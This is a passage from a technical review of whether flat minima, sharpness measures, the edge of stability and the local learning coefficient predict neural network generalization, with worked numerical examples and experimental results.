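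An older argument is that flat minima generalize better because they correspond to simpler models. *Flat Minima* (Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, 1997) calls a minimum flat if it belongs to a large, connected region of weights that all give nearly the same error. Weights in such a region need little precision. If any value between 0.6 and 0.8 works, one can store the weight as 0.7, but a weight that has to lie between 0.7341 and 0.7343 needs four digits. By the principle of minimum description length, models with shorter descriptions should generalize better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think flatness alone guaranteed a short description, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes. They argued that the minimum should also be equally flat for every weight.

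### The large-batch experiments

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived interest in flat minima with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, which examines why networks trained on large batches do worse on new data. They trained six classifiers with the Adam optimizer, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They continued each run until the loss stopped improving and repeated every setting five times.

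They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss, and reported the rise as a percentage of (1 + the original loss). In the results below, each weight could move by at most 0.001 × (1 + its absolute value).

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
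| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the differences in test accuracy are mostly differences in the generalization gap. In all six pairs the flatter network was more accurate, but the difference in sharpness was a poor predictor of the difference in accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch network was about 170 times as sharp as the small-batch one and 0.2 points less accurate, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network the large-batch version was 9 times as sharp and about 3 points less accurate.

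Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they reach a flat one. To test this, they saved a copy of a network after each of 100 passes through the data with small batches, then continued training each copy with large batches. Copies saved early ended at sharp minima and had poor test accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter minima and were more accurate. This fits their explanation, but the later copies had also had more small-batch training, which may have improved their accuracy in other ways.

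Batch size could produce the association seen in the experiments even if sharpness had no effect on accuracy. Results in one of the paper's appendices suggest this. When Keskar and colleagues added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep large-batch networks became slightly more accurate than small-batch networks trained on the same images, with 90.3% against 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% against 63.1% on CIFAR-100. The shallow large-batch networks came within two points of their small-batch counterparts. Yet the deep large-batch CIFAR-10 network had a sharpness of 469, about 54 times that of the original small-batch network, which was less accurate.

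The number of updates also differed. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST images takes about 234 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 6,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that later researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to the small number of updates and recovered the lost accuracy by adjusting that number. It also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, after changes to the learning-rate schedule.

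### The argument from rescaling

Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes. Suppose the target for the two-weight network introduced earlier is 2, so the weights (1, 2) fit the single training example exactly. At such a minimum, λmax is w₁² + w₂², which equals 5 for these weights. Rescaling them to (10, 0.2) raises λmax to 100.04 without changing the function.

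Rescaling can raise λmax without limit, so any network that generalizes well has an equivalent that is sharper than any given network that generalizes badly. Dinh and colleagues extended this argument to deeper networks, where rescaling several layers together can make many eigenvalues large at once. They did this to address the possible objection that a few steep directions do not matter if most are flat.

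Worst-case sharpness in a ball fails for a slightly different reason. Take ρ = 0.1 and rescale the weights to (0.1, 20). The ball now includes a point where the first weight is zero, and there the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 2. In the ball around (1, 2), the loss never exceeds about 0.026. The same trick works in any ReLU network, because one can shrink a layer until the ball is large enough to erase it. (Volume fails in the opposite way. Every minimum of such a network lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, so all minima come out equally flat.)

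Sharpness also depends on the units of the weights. If the loss has a curvature of 5 with respect to a weight w, and w is rewritten as 10u, the curvature with respect to u is 500. Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness is not informative about generalization unless one specifies and justifies the parametrization.

Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a random 100-dimensional slice of the weight space. On this measure, the large-batch networks were about 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. Dinh and colleagues could not find a ReLU rescaling that defeats this measure, but they showed that it fails in networks with weight normalization, where scaling up the underlying weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily flat. All six networks in the large-batch experiments used batch normalization, which allows a similar change of scale.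 The small-batch weights had also moved 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as the large-batch weights. If that made them larger, some of the small-batch networks' flatness may reflect only the size of their weights.

### Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness

One fix is to let each weight change in proportion to its own size. *ASAM* (Kwon et al., 2021) proposed this measure, called adaptive sharpness. If every weight in the small network can change by up to 10%, the output at (1, 2) can rise from 2 to 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42. At (10, 0.2), it can rise to 11 × 0.22, which is also 2.42. The general proof uses the same cancellation, in which multiplying a weight by c also multiplies its allowed change by c, so the set of reachable functions stays the same.

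Adaptive sharpness therefore does not change under any symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants, such as rescaling between ReLU layers, scaling the weights in front of a normalization layer, or multiplying one of the two matrices in an attention layer by a number and dividing the other by it.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines the trace of the Hessian with the size of the weights. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) reports that the measure is invariant to rescaling whole layers or single neurons. In the small network, for instance, w₁² times the curvature along w₁ is 4 at both (1, 2) and (10, 0.2). Relative flatness comes from a theorem that splits the generalization gap into how well the training data represent the distribution and how robust the network is to changes in its features. It addresses only the robustness part,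 so the gap can be large at a minimum that is flat by this measure if the training data are unrepresentative.

Neither repair accounts for the network's confidence, which affects sharpness because cross-entropy flattens as the outputs grow. In a two-class problem, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is about 0.105 when the correct class leads by 2 and about 0.000045 when it leads by 10. Multiplying all outputs by five raises the lead from 2 to 10, which makes the loss on that example over 2,000 times flatter without changing the predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the outputs by their standard deviation before computing sharpness.

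*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that such networks can fit all their training data at arbitrarily flat minima, so flatness alone cannot guarantee generalization. It also proves a generalization guarantee for flat minima where the network is not too confident.

### Tests on modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness indicates how well modern networks generalize. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalization, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and measured generalization mainly by test error. In the main experiments, they searched for the worst-case change to the weights on batches of 256 training examples,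 a version of the measure that earlier work had suggested was among the most promising.

One study first examined 56 vision transformers trained from scratch to classify ImageNet photographs, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. After output normalization, the networks formed two clusters by sharpness, depending on whether training had randomly switched off parts of the network. The clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Without output normalization, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

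The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Most had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ImageNet. On sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs, the flatter versions did consistently worse. The learning rate probably explains this, since high learning rates led to flatter minima but also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

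Sharpness gave almost no indication of how well language models generalized. The experiment used 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such copies ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on one part of a harder test set, but the rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04.

These failures might have come from using transformers, large datasets or networks that had not fully fitted their training data. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the correlation was −0.68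 without output normalization. Some transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed tenfold.

The positive result for ResNets may explain why earlier studies were more encouraging. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, sharpness correlated mainly with the learning rate. Sharpness therefore looks like a good indicator of generalization when higher learning rates help, as they do for ResNets trained from scratch, but its correlation with generalization reverses when they do harm, as in fine-tuning.

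A simple model suggests that no single definition of sharpness could work for all data. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by a coefficient that is itself the product of two weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions and with suitable scaling, the network's average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. For a solution with coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 4. For one with coefficients (2, 2, 2, 2), the average-case measure is 8 and the worst-case measure is 2. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Low average-case sharpness is the better sign of generalization when only a few inputs matter, and low worst-case sharpness is better when all of them do.

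### Removing the symmetries of attention

Da Silva and colleagues suspected that adaptive sharpness had failed on transformers because it misses most of the symmetry in attention. Attention multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so a change to the key matrix can undo any invertible transformation of the query matrix. Such a transformation mixes weights together, so adaptive sharpness can't compensate for it by scaling each weight's allowed perturbation by that weight's size.

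An example with two query weights and two key weights shows the problem. The query weights (1, 0) and key weights (1, 0) have the product 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. An invertible matrix can turn them into (2, 1) and (1, −1), whose product is also 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the function stays the same. If every weight can change by up to 10%, the product can reach 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 with the original weights and 2.2 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.61 with the transformed weights, so the adaptive sharpness is different.

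An alternative measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point, so it ignores movement between them when measuring the size of a change. The resulting space is curved, so the search for the highest loss follows geodesics, which are the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space. Without the curvature, the method reduces to existing forms of adaptive sharpness. The experiments used two ways of measuring distance in this space.

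| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The values are Kendall's tau between sharpness and the generalization gap (or test loss, for the diagonal networks). Da Silva and colleagues found a stronger correlation in every setting. The BERT result is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 35 networks an unrelated measure would typically give a tau within about 0.12 of zero.

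But the sign of the correlation varies. Flatter BERT models had smaller generalization gaps, while flatter CLIP models had larger ones. A plausible explanation for the diagonal networks is that only a tenth of the inputs mattered in their task, while the worst-case measure favours spread-out solutions. No comparable explanation exists for CLIP. Da Silva and colleagues say that the unexplained sign limits the measure's use for prediction, because a user who doesn't know it in advance needs test results from similar networks to find out whether flatter or sharper ones generalize better.

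Removing symmetries thus gives equivalent networks the same score, but it doesn't establish what that score indicates about generalization. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness after removing symmetries, and proves theorems that connect it to generalization and to how smoothly the output varies with the input. Such theorems would support using flatness as an indicator only if the flatness they describe also ranked real networks correctly, including the CLIP models.

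### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites the success of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and its adaptive version as support for a strong link between sharpness and test error. At each step of gradient descent, SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This procedure approximately minimizes the training loss plus its worst-case sharpness.

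SAM often improves test accuracy, but it changes more than sharpness. In the small network, moving from (1, 2) to (√2, √2) lowers λmax from 5 to 4 without changing the output for any input. Reducing raw sharpness therefore cannot improve generalization by itself. When SAM helps, it must also have changed the function the network computes, and something about that change may be responsible for the improvement.

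In earlier work, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM's success depends on choosing the uphill step from a small subset of the training examples. This is another reason to doubt that flatness of the overall loss causes SAM's success, since it is not obvious why using a small subset should matter if it did. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, where many of the networks had been trained with SAM, the networks with the lowest sharpness did not consistently generalize best.

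None of this refutes the causal claim. A better test would be to lower a symmetry-corrected sharpness measure by several methods and check whether equal reductions improve accuracy by similar amounts. If accuracy improved only when SAM made the reductions, something else that SAM does would have to explain the improvement.

### The edge of stability

Training settings can directly influence sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked sharpness, defined as λmax, throughout training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set.

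On a quadratic (bowl-shaped) loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If the curvature is a, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each jump is larger than the last.

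In real networks, sharpness usually keeps rising while it is below the limit of 2/η, a pattern Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. For one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness λmax rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

With ordinary step sizes η, sharpness reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above it. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. After sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then kept falling overall, with short-term fluctuations, while sharpness stayed near the limit.

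They then changed the step size during training to test its role. A network at the edge of stability with η = 2/200 had a sharpness of about 200. When they cut η to 2/300, sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached about 300. Momentum also changes the limit predictably. For the most common form, with momentum β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, so β = 0.9 raises it from 200 to 380 at η = 0.01.

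Step size is a serious confounder when sharpness (λmax) is used as an indicator of generalization. Two full-batch runs with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 will tend to end with sharpness near 200 and 100, whatever they have learned. If larger steps also happen to improve test accuracy, sharpness will correlate with the generalization gap, but so will the step size, which is known without any measurement. Cohen and colleagues explicitly do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalization.

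Different kinds of solution can also have the same final sharpness. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* finds that gradient descent with a large step size η can reach a sharpness of 2/η either by making the function smoother or by making its predictions more confident. Only the smoothness is a plausible reason for good generalization.

Most people train with small batches, where the law is less exact. Sharpness does not settle at a fixed value under SGD, but larger steps and smaller batches usually keep it lower, which matches the large-batch experiments. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies an exactly solvable model and finds that SGD can favour solutions where its gradients fluctuate least. These are the flattest solutions only under special conditions, so the noise in small batches need not lead to flat minima.

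### Laws of training and measures of generalization

The regularity of this behaviour has encouraged some researchers to think that deep learning will have a theory like those in physics. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls this theory "learning mechanics". It argues that researchers know the exact equations of training and can record every quantity in it, so the obstacle is complexity. Physicists deal with similar complexity in a gas by relating pressure, volume and temperature without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise describe aggregate statistics instead of individual weights.

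Simon and colleagues use the edge of stability as one of their main examples, alongside scaling laws, which predict a model's test loss from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Theorists can explain part of the edge of stability. When the weights oscillate along a steep direction, the third derivatives of the loss push them towards flatter regions, which counteracts progressive sharpening. Later work modelled whole training runs as smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature, and its predictions closely matched experiments. No one can yet explain progressive sharpening quantitatively in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues also warn that most aggregate statistics follow no simple law, or at least don't appear to until they are plotted against the right quantity.

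Simon and colleagues make a strong case for lawful statistics for sharpness, but it supports a claim about training rather than generalization. The law predicts λmax from the step size without using test data. They also discuss the hypothesis that learning rate and batch size influence the final network largely by penalizing curvature, which could connect the law to generalization. Even if this hypothesis is right, it remains to be shown that lower curvature itself improves performance on new data, and the results for CLIP and BERT suggest that whether it does depends on the task.

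At the edge of stability, λmax stays near 2 divided by the step size, which limits what sharpness can reveal about generalization. If ten networks are trained by full-batch gradient descent with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, and all reach the edge of stability, each will have a λmax of about 200. Their generalization gaps could range from 2 to 20 points, and λmax could not be used to identify the best or the worst.

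## The local learning coefficient and stages of training

Curvature describes a minimum poorly when the loss is exactly flat in some directions, as it usually is in a neural network. The two-weight network, for example, fits its single training example at every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 2. At (1, 2), the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The standard estimate of the volume of nearby low-loss weights divides by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero makes the estimate infinite. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by considering only a small ball around the minimum and measuring how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, rather than how large that volume is.

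### Volume scaling

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines V(ε) as the volume of weights, within a small ball around a local minimum, whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby weights keep the loss within ε of the minimum even when ε is small.

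Suppose there is one weight w and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 2.

For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, as it would be if the weight had no effect on the loss. The Hessian is therefore zero in both cases, but the local learning coefficient is 1/4 in the first and 0 in the second. The loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w² but the same coefficient. For this reason, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises against picturing the coefficient as the breadth of a basin.

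When the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a different weight, its local learning coefficient is the sum of the terms' coefficients. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a sum of d quadratic terms has a coefficient of d/2. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats twice the coefficient as an effective parameter count.

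The coefficient also stays the same when the weights are rescaled. In the two-weight network it is 1/2 at both (1, 2) and (10, 0.2), because each point has one quadratic direction and one flat one. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum, including rescaling and the symmetries of attention.

### Fit against complexity

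The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over weights and shifts it towards those that explain the data. The distribution concentrates in the region of weights with the lowest free energy. For n training examples, a region's free energy is approximately nL + λ ln n, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient.

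Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,092 and 1,361, which favors the simpler region. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,115 and 9,576, which favors the region with the lower loss. The favored region changes at around 42,600 examples.

The theory also connects the coefficient to generalization. According to *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2024), when the learner averages its predictions over the region, its expected test error exceeds the best in the region by about λ/n. This is a stronger theoretical basis than most sharpness measures have, but the formula does not cover gradient descent, which produces a single set of weights.

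### The estimator

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

1. Record the training loss at the trained weights.
2. Starting there, take many small steps. Each step combines a gradient step on a random batch, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise. (This is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method.)
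3. Average the training loss over the weights visited, and subtract the loss from step 1.
4. Multiply the result by nβ, where n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, is normally 1/ln n.

With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. The one-weight examples show why the method works. If the loss is w² and the pull is negligible, the average loss over the samples is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

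The estimates closely matched known values in deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) with up to 100 million parameters. Few other kinds of network have known values to check against. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), general formulas remain largely unknown even for three-layer networks. For ordinary networks, Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between similar models.

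One experiment trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the local learning coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. As with sharpness, though, the learning rate could be affecting the coefficient and the accuracy separately.

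### Choosing a checkpoint for later tasks

Munn and Wei tested whether free energy, measured only on the original training data, predicts how well a saved network (a checkpoint) later adapts to new tasks. They trained ResNet-18 on 64 classes of small images, then fine-tuned it for 100 steps on 20 new classes. In a second test, each task had only five classes with five examples each. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and accuracy after fine-tuning, across 85 checkpoints.

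| Measure before fine-tuning | All 20 new classes | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity (how strongly outputs vary with inputs) | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse (how tightly each class clusters in the last layer) | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Free energy has a clear advantage when data are scarce. But the 85 checkpoints come from only 17 training settings with five random seeds each. Munn and Wei also chose to vary learning rate, batch size and momentum because these were already known to affect free energy. Always picking the checkpoint with the largest learning rate might have worked nearly as well. The comparison also omits the trace of the Hessian, which earlier work had linked to later performance in language models.

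The supporting theorem requires the original data to cover the new task, so it is uninformative if, for example, a network trained only on horses must classify cars. Munn and Wei also note that free energy, unlike the coefficient, is not invariant to rescaling, and that it is still difficult to estimate for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### What can go wrong with an estimate

The sampler needs careful tuning. Hoogland and colleagues show that estimates diverge if the gradient term is too large and fail to converge if the steps are too small. If the pull toward the trained weights is too weak, the sampler moves to weights with a lower loss. The pull also depends on the ordinary distance between weights, so rescaling the weights can change the estimate even when it leaves the true coefficient unchanged.

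The estimated coefficient can also depend on the loss tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a loss with a small quadratic term and a larger quartic one, such as 0.01w² + w⁴. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The volume of weights with loss below the tolerance shrinks as if the coefficient were 1/4 when the tolerance is far above 0.0002, and as if it were 1/2 when the tolerance is far below. The definition gives 1/2, but a sampler that mostly visits higher losses will give an estimate closer to 1/4.

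A more basic problem is that the coefficient is defined only at a minimum, but tracking it through training means measuring it where the loss is still falling. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the estimate on a pure slope, with no curvature. It is −t²h²‖g‖², where t is nβ, h is the radius that the pull allows and ‖g‖ is the gradient norm. With t = 100, h = 0.01 and a gradient norm of 1, the estimate is −1, and doubling the radius makes it −4, even though a true coefficient can't be negative.

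Cai proposes using the variance of the loss across the samples, which needs no baseline loss but still depends on the radius. This variance also includes noise from the random batches. In five small networks trained on MNIST, the raw variance fell between the 40th and 100th passes through the data. After Cai subtracted the batch noise, which made up 77.5% of the variance at the 40th pass, the remaining variance in all five networks instead dipped in mid-training and then rose.

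### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to predict the next output in a series of input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. The researchers placed a stage boundary wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour or internal structure within each stage.

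| Stage | Training steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the one before |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve with more context |
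| Language 5 | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
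| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | None |

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. After seeing the name "Dursley" once, for example, the language model became better at completing it.

Some of the matches are close: removing the language model's information about position made almost no difference until the boundary between its first two stages. Others are looser. For example, the heads that later formed the induction mechanism had begun to work together during the second stage, before their attention patterns changed. The first four language stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, as did all five regression stages. In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalue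 of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries.

The coefficient fell during the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* also reports a fall as attention heads specialize. The usual free-energy account describes jumps to a lower loss and a higher coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues say nobody has a full theory of the falls. A fall does not necessarily mean the model has improved, since the regression model became less robust during its third stage.

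A plateau suggests that something may have changed, but it doesn't prove that there was a distinct stage. Its location depends on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time scale and the slope that counts as flat. In three of the five language runs, the last stage split in two, and Hoogland and colleagues found no change that matched the last stage of either model. They also looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and so much happens during training that they might have found something in almost any interval. A stronger test would compare the matches they found with those for randomly placed boundaries.

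### Individual attention heads

A single local learning coefficient for a whole network doesn't let us tell which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) vary only the weights of one attention head and keep the rest fixed. They can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

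They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model and grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed over training. The groups matched a separate classification based on what the heads did. Induction heads had low coefficients, while heads that memorized many common token combinations had high ones, which fits the idea that the coefficient measures complexity.

Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient when measured on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's worst-affected predictions did involve more punctuation and special characters than when they disabled the other head. They also used the coefficient curves to find a group of heads in both layers that cooperate to match nested brackets, and interventions on the activations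 supported this. They trust the ordering of the estimates but not their exact values.

### A billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that other researchers have applied the coefficient and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but had no independently identified mechanism to check their results against. They identified one in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public checkpoints, by using interventions alone to find 26 components that help it close brackets correctly. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They replaced the training loss with the difference from each checkpoint's own predictions, so that each checkpoint would be an exact minimum.

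At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in a similar order to the effects of disabling them, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. But the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. Pulling the samples more strongly toward the trained weights prevented this, but the samples then reflected only that pull.

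When Ji and colleagues kept the samples where predictions stayed the same, curvature explained almost the entire estimate. At one setting, the correction for quartic terms was 0.032% of the estimate. The distinction between w² and w⁴, the main theoretical reason to prefer the coefficient to the Hessian, therefore hardly mattered at that scale. The estimate still differed from the Hessian's trace, because it approximately counts the directions with curvature above a threshold, while the trace adds up the curvature. But lowering the threshold a hundredfold raised the typical count about fifteenfold, with no sign of settling at a fixed value.

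This count was also a poor guide to when the bracket mechanism developed. Among the 118 components outside the mechanism, changes in the count between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of disabling a component, but among the 26 inside it the median was only 0.09. The standard sampler's estimates correlated at 0.46 with how well a probe could read off the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which the local measurements missed. Those estimates may therefore contain a useful signal even though they don't measure the local coefficient. The agreement at the final checkpoint was also specific to the artificial bracket strings, and the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

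## Tests of many measures on thousands of networks

Researchers who propose an indicator of generalization usually publish an experiment in which it works, often with a few dozen networks that differ in one or two settings. These results are hard to compare because each experiment uses different networks. Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures on one large collection of networks, and later comparisons have built on their design.

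They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), optimizer, depth and width. They tried three values of each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination. Five repetitions and further training on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

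Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01. If they had instead used a fixed number of passes through the data, the networks that train fastest would have ended with the lowest loss, and the loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Augmented networks often can't reach a loss of 0.01 and also generalize better, so any measure that reflects the training loss would have looked like a good predictor. The researchers also merged each batch normalization layer into the weights before it, which removes the arbitrary scale that normalization allows.

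### Confounding and grouped rank correlation

In this collection, deeper networks had smaller gaps. Any quantity that falls as layers are added would therefore correlate with the gap, even if it had nothing else to do with generalization. Depth would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the measure and the gap.

Six invented networks show how a confounded measure can earn a good rank correlation.

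| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 31 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 21 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 11 | 2 |

Of the 15 pairs, the measure orders the 12 with different depths correctly and the three with the same depth wrongly, so Kendall's tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. But someone who used this measure to choose a learning rate would choose the wrong one every time.

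Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to compute tau only within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, and then to average:

- ψᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × the sum of tau over the mᵢ groups in which only hyperparameter i varies
- Ψ = (ψ₁ + … + ψₙ)/n, for n hyperparameters

In the example, two groups vary only in depth, one for each learning rate, and tau is 1 in both. Three groups vary only in learning rate, and tau is −1 in all three. The average Ψ is therefore (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In the real collection, each hyperparameter has 729 groups of three networks. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have an overall tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

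Grouping doesn't remove all confounding. Even when two networks differ only in learning rate, the learning rate may affect the measure and the gap separately. A high Ψ means that a measure moves in the right direction when one familiar setting changes, but not that it causes the gap. Jiang and colleagues call the score a small step towards a causal test.

### Which families did well

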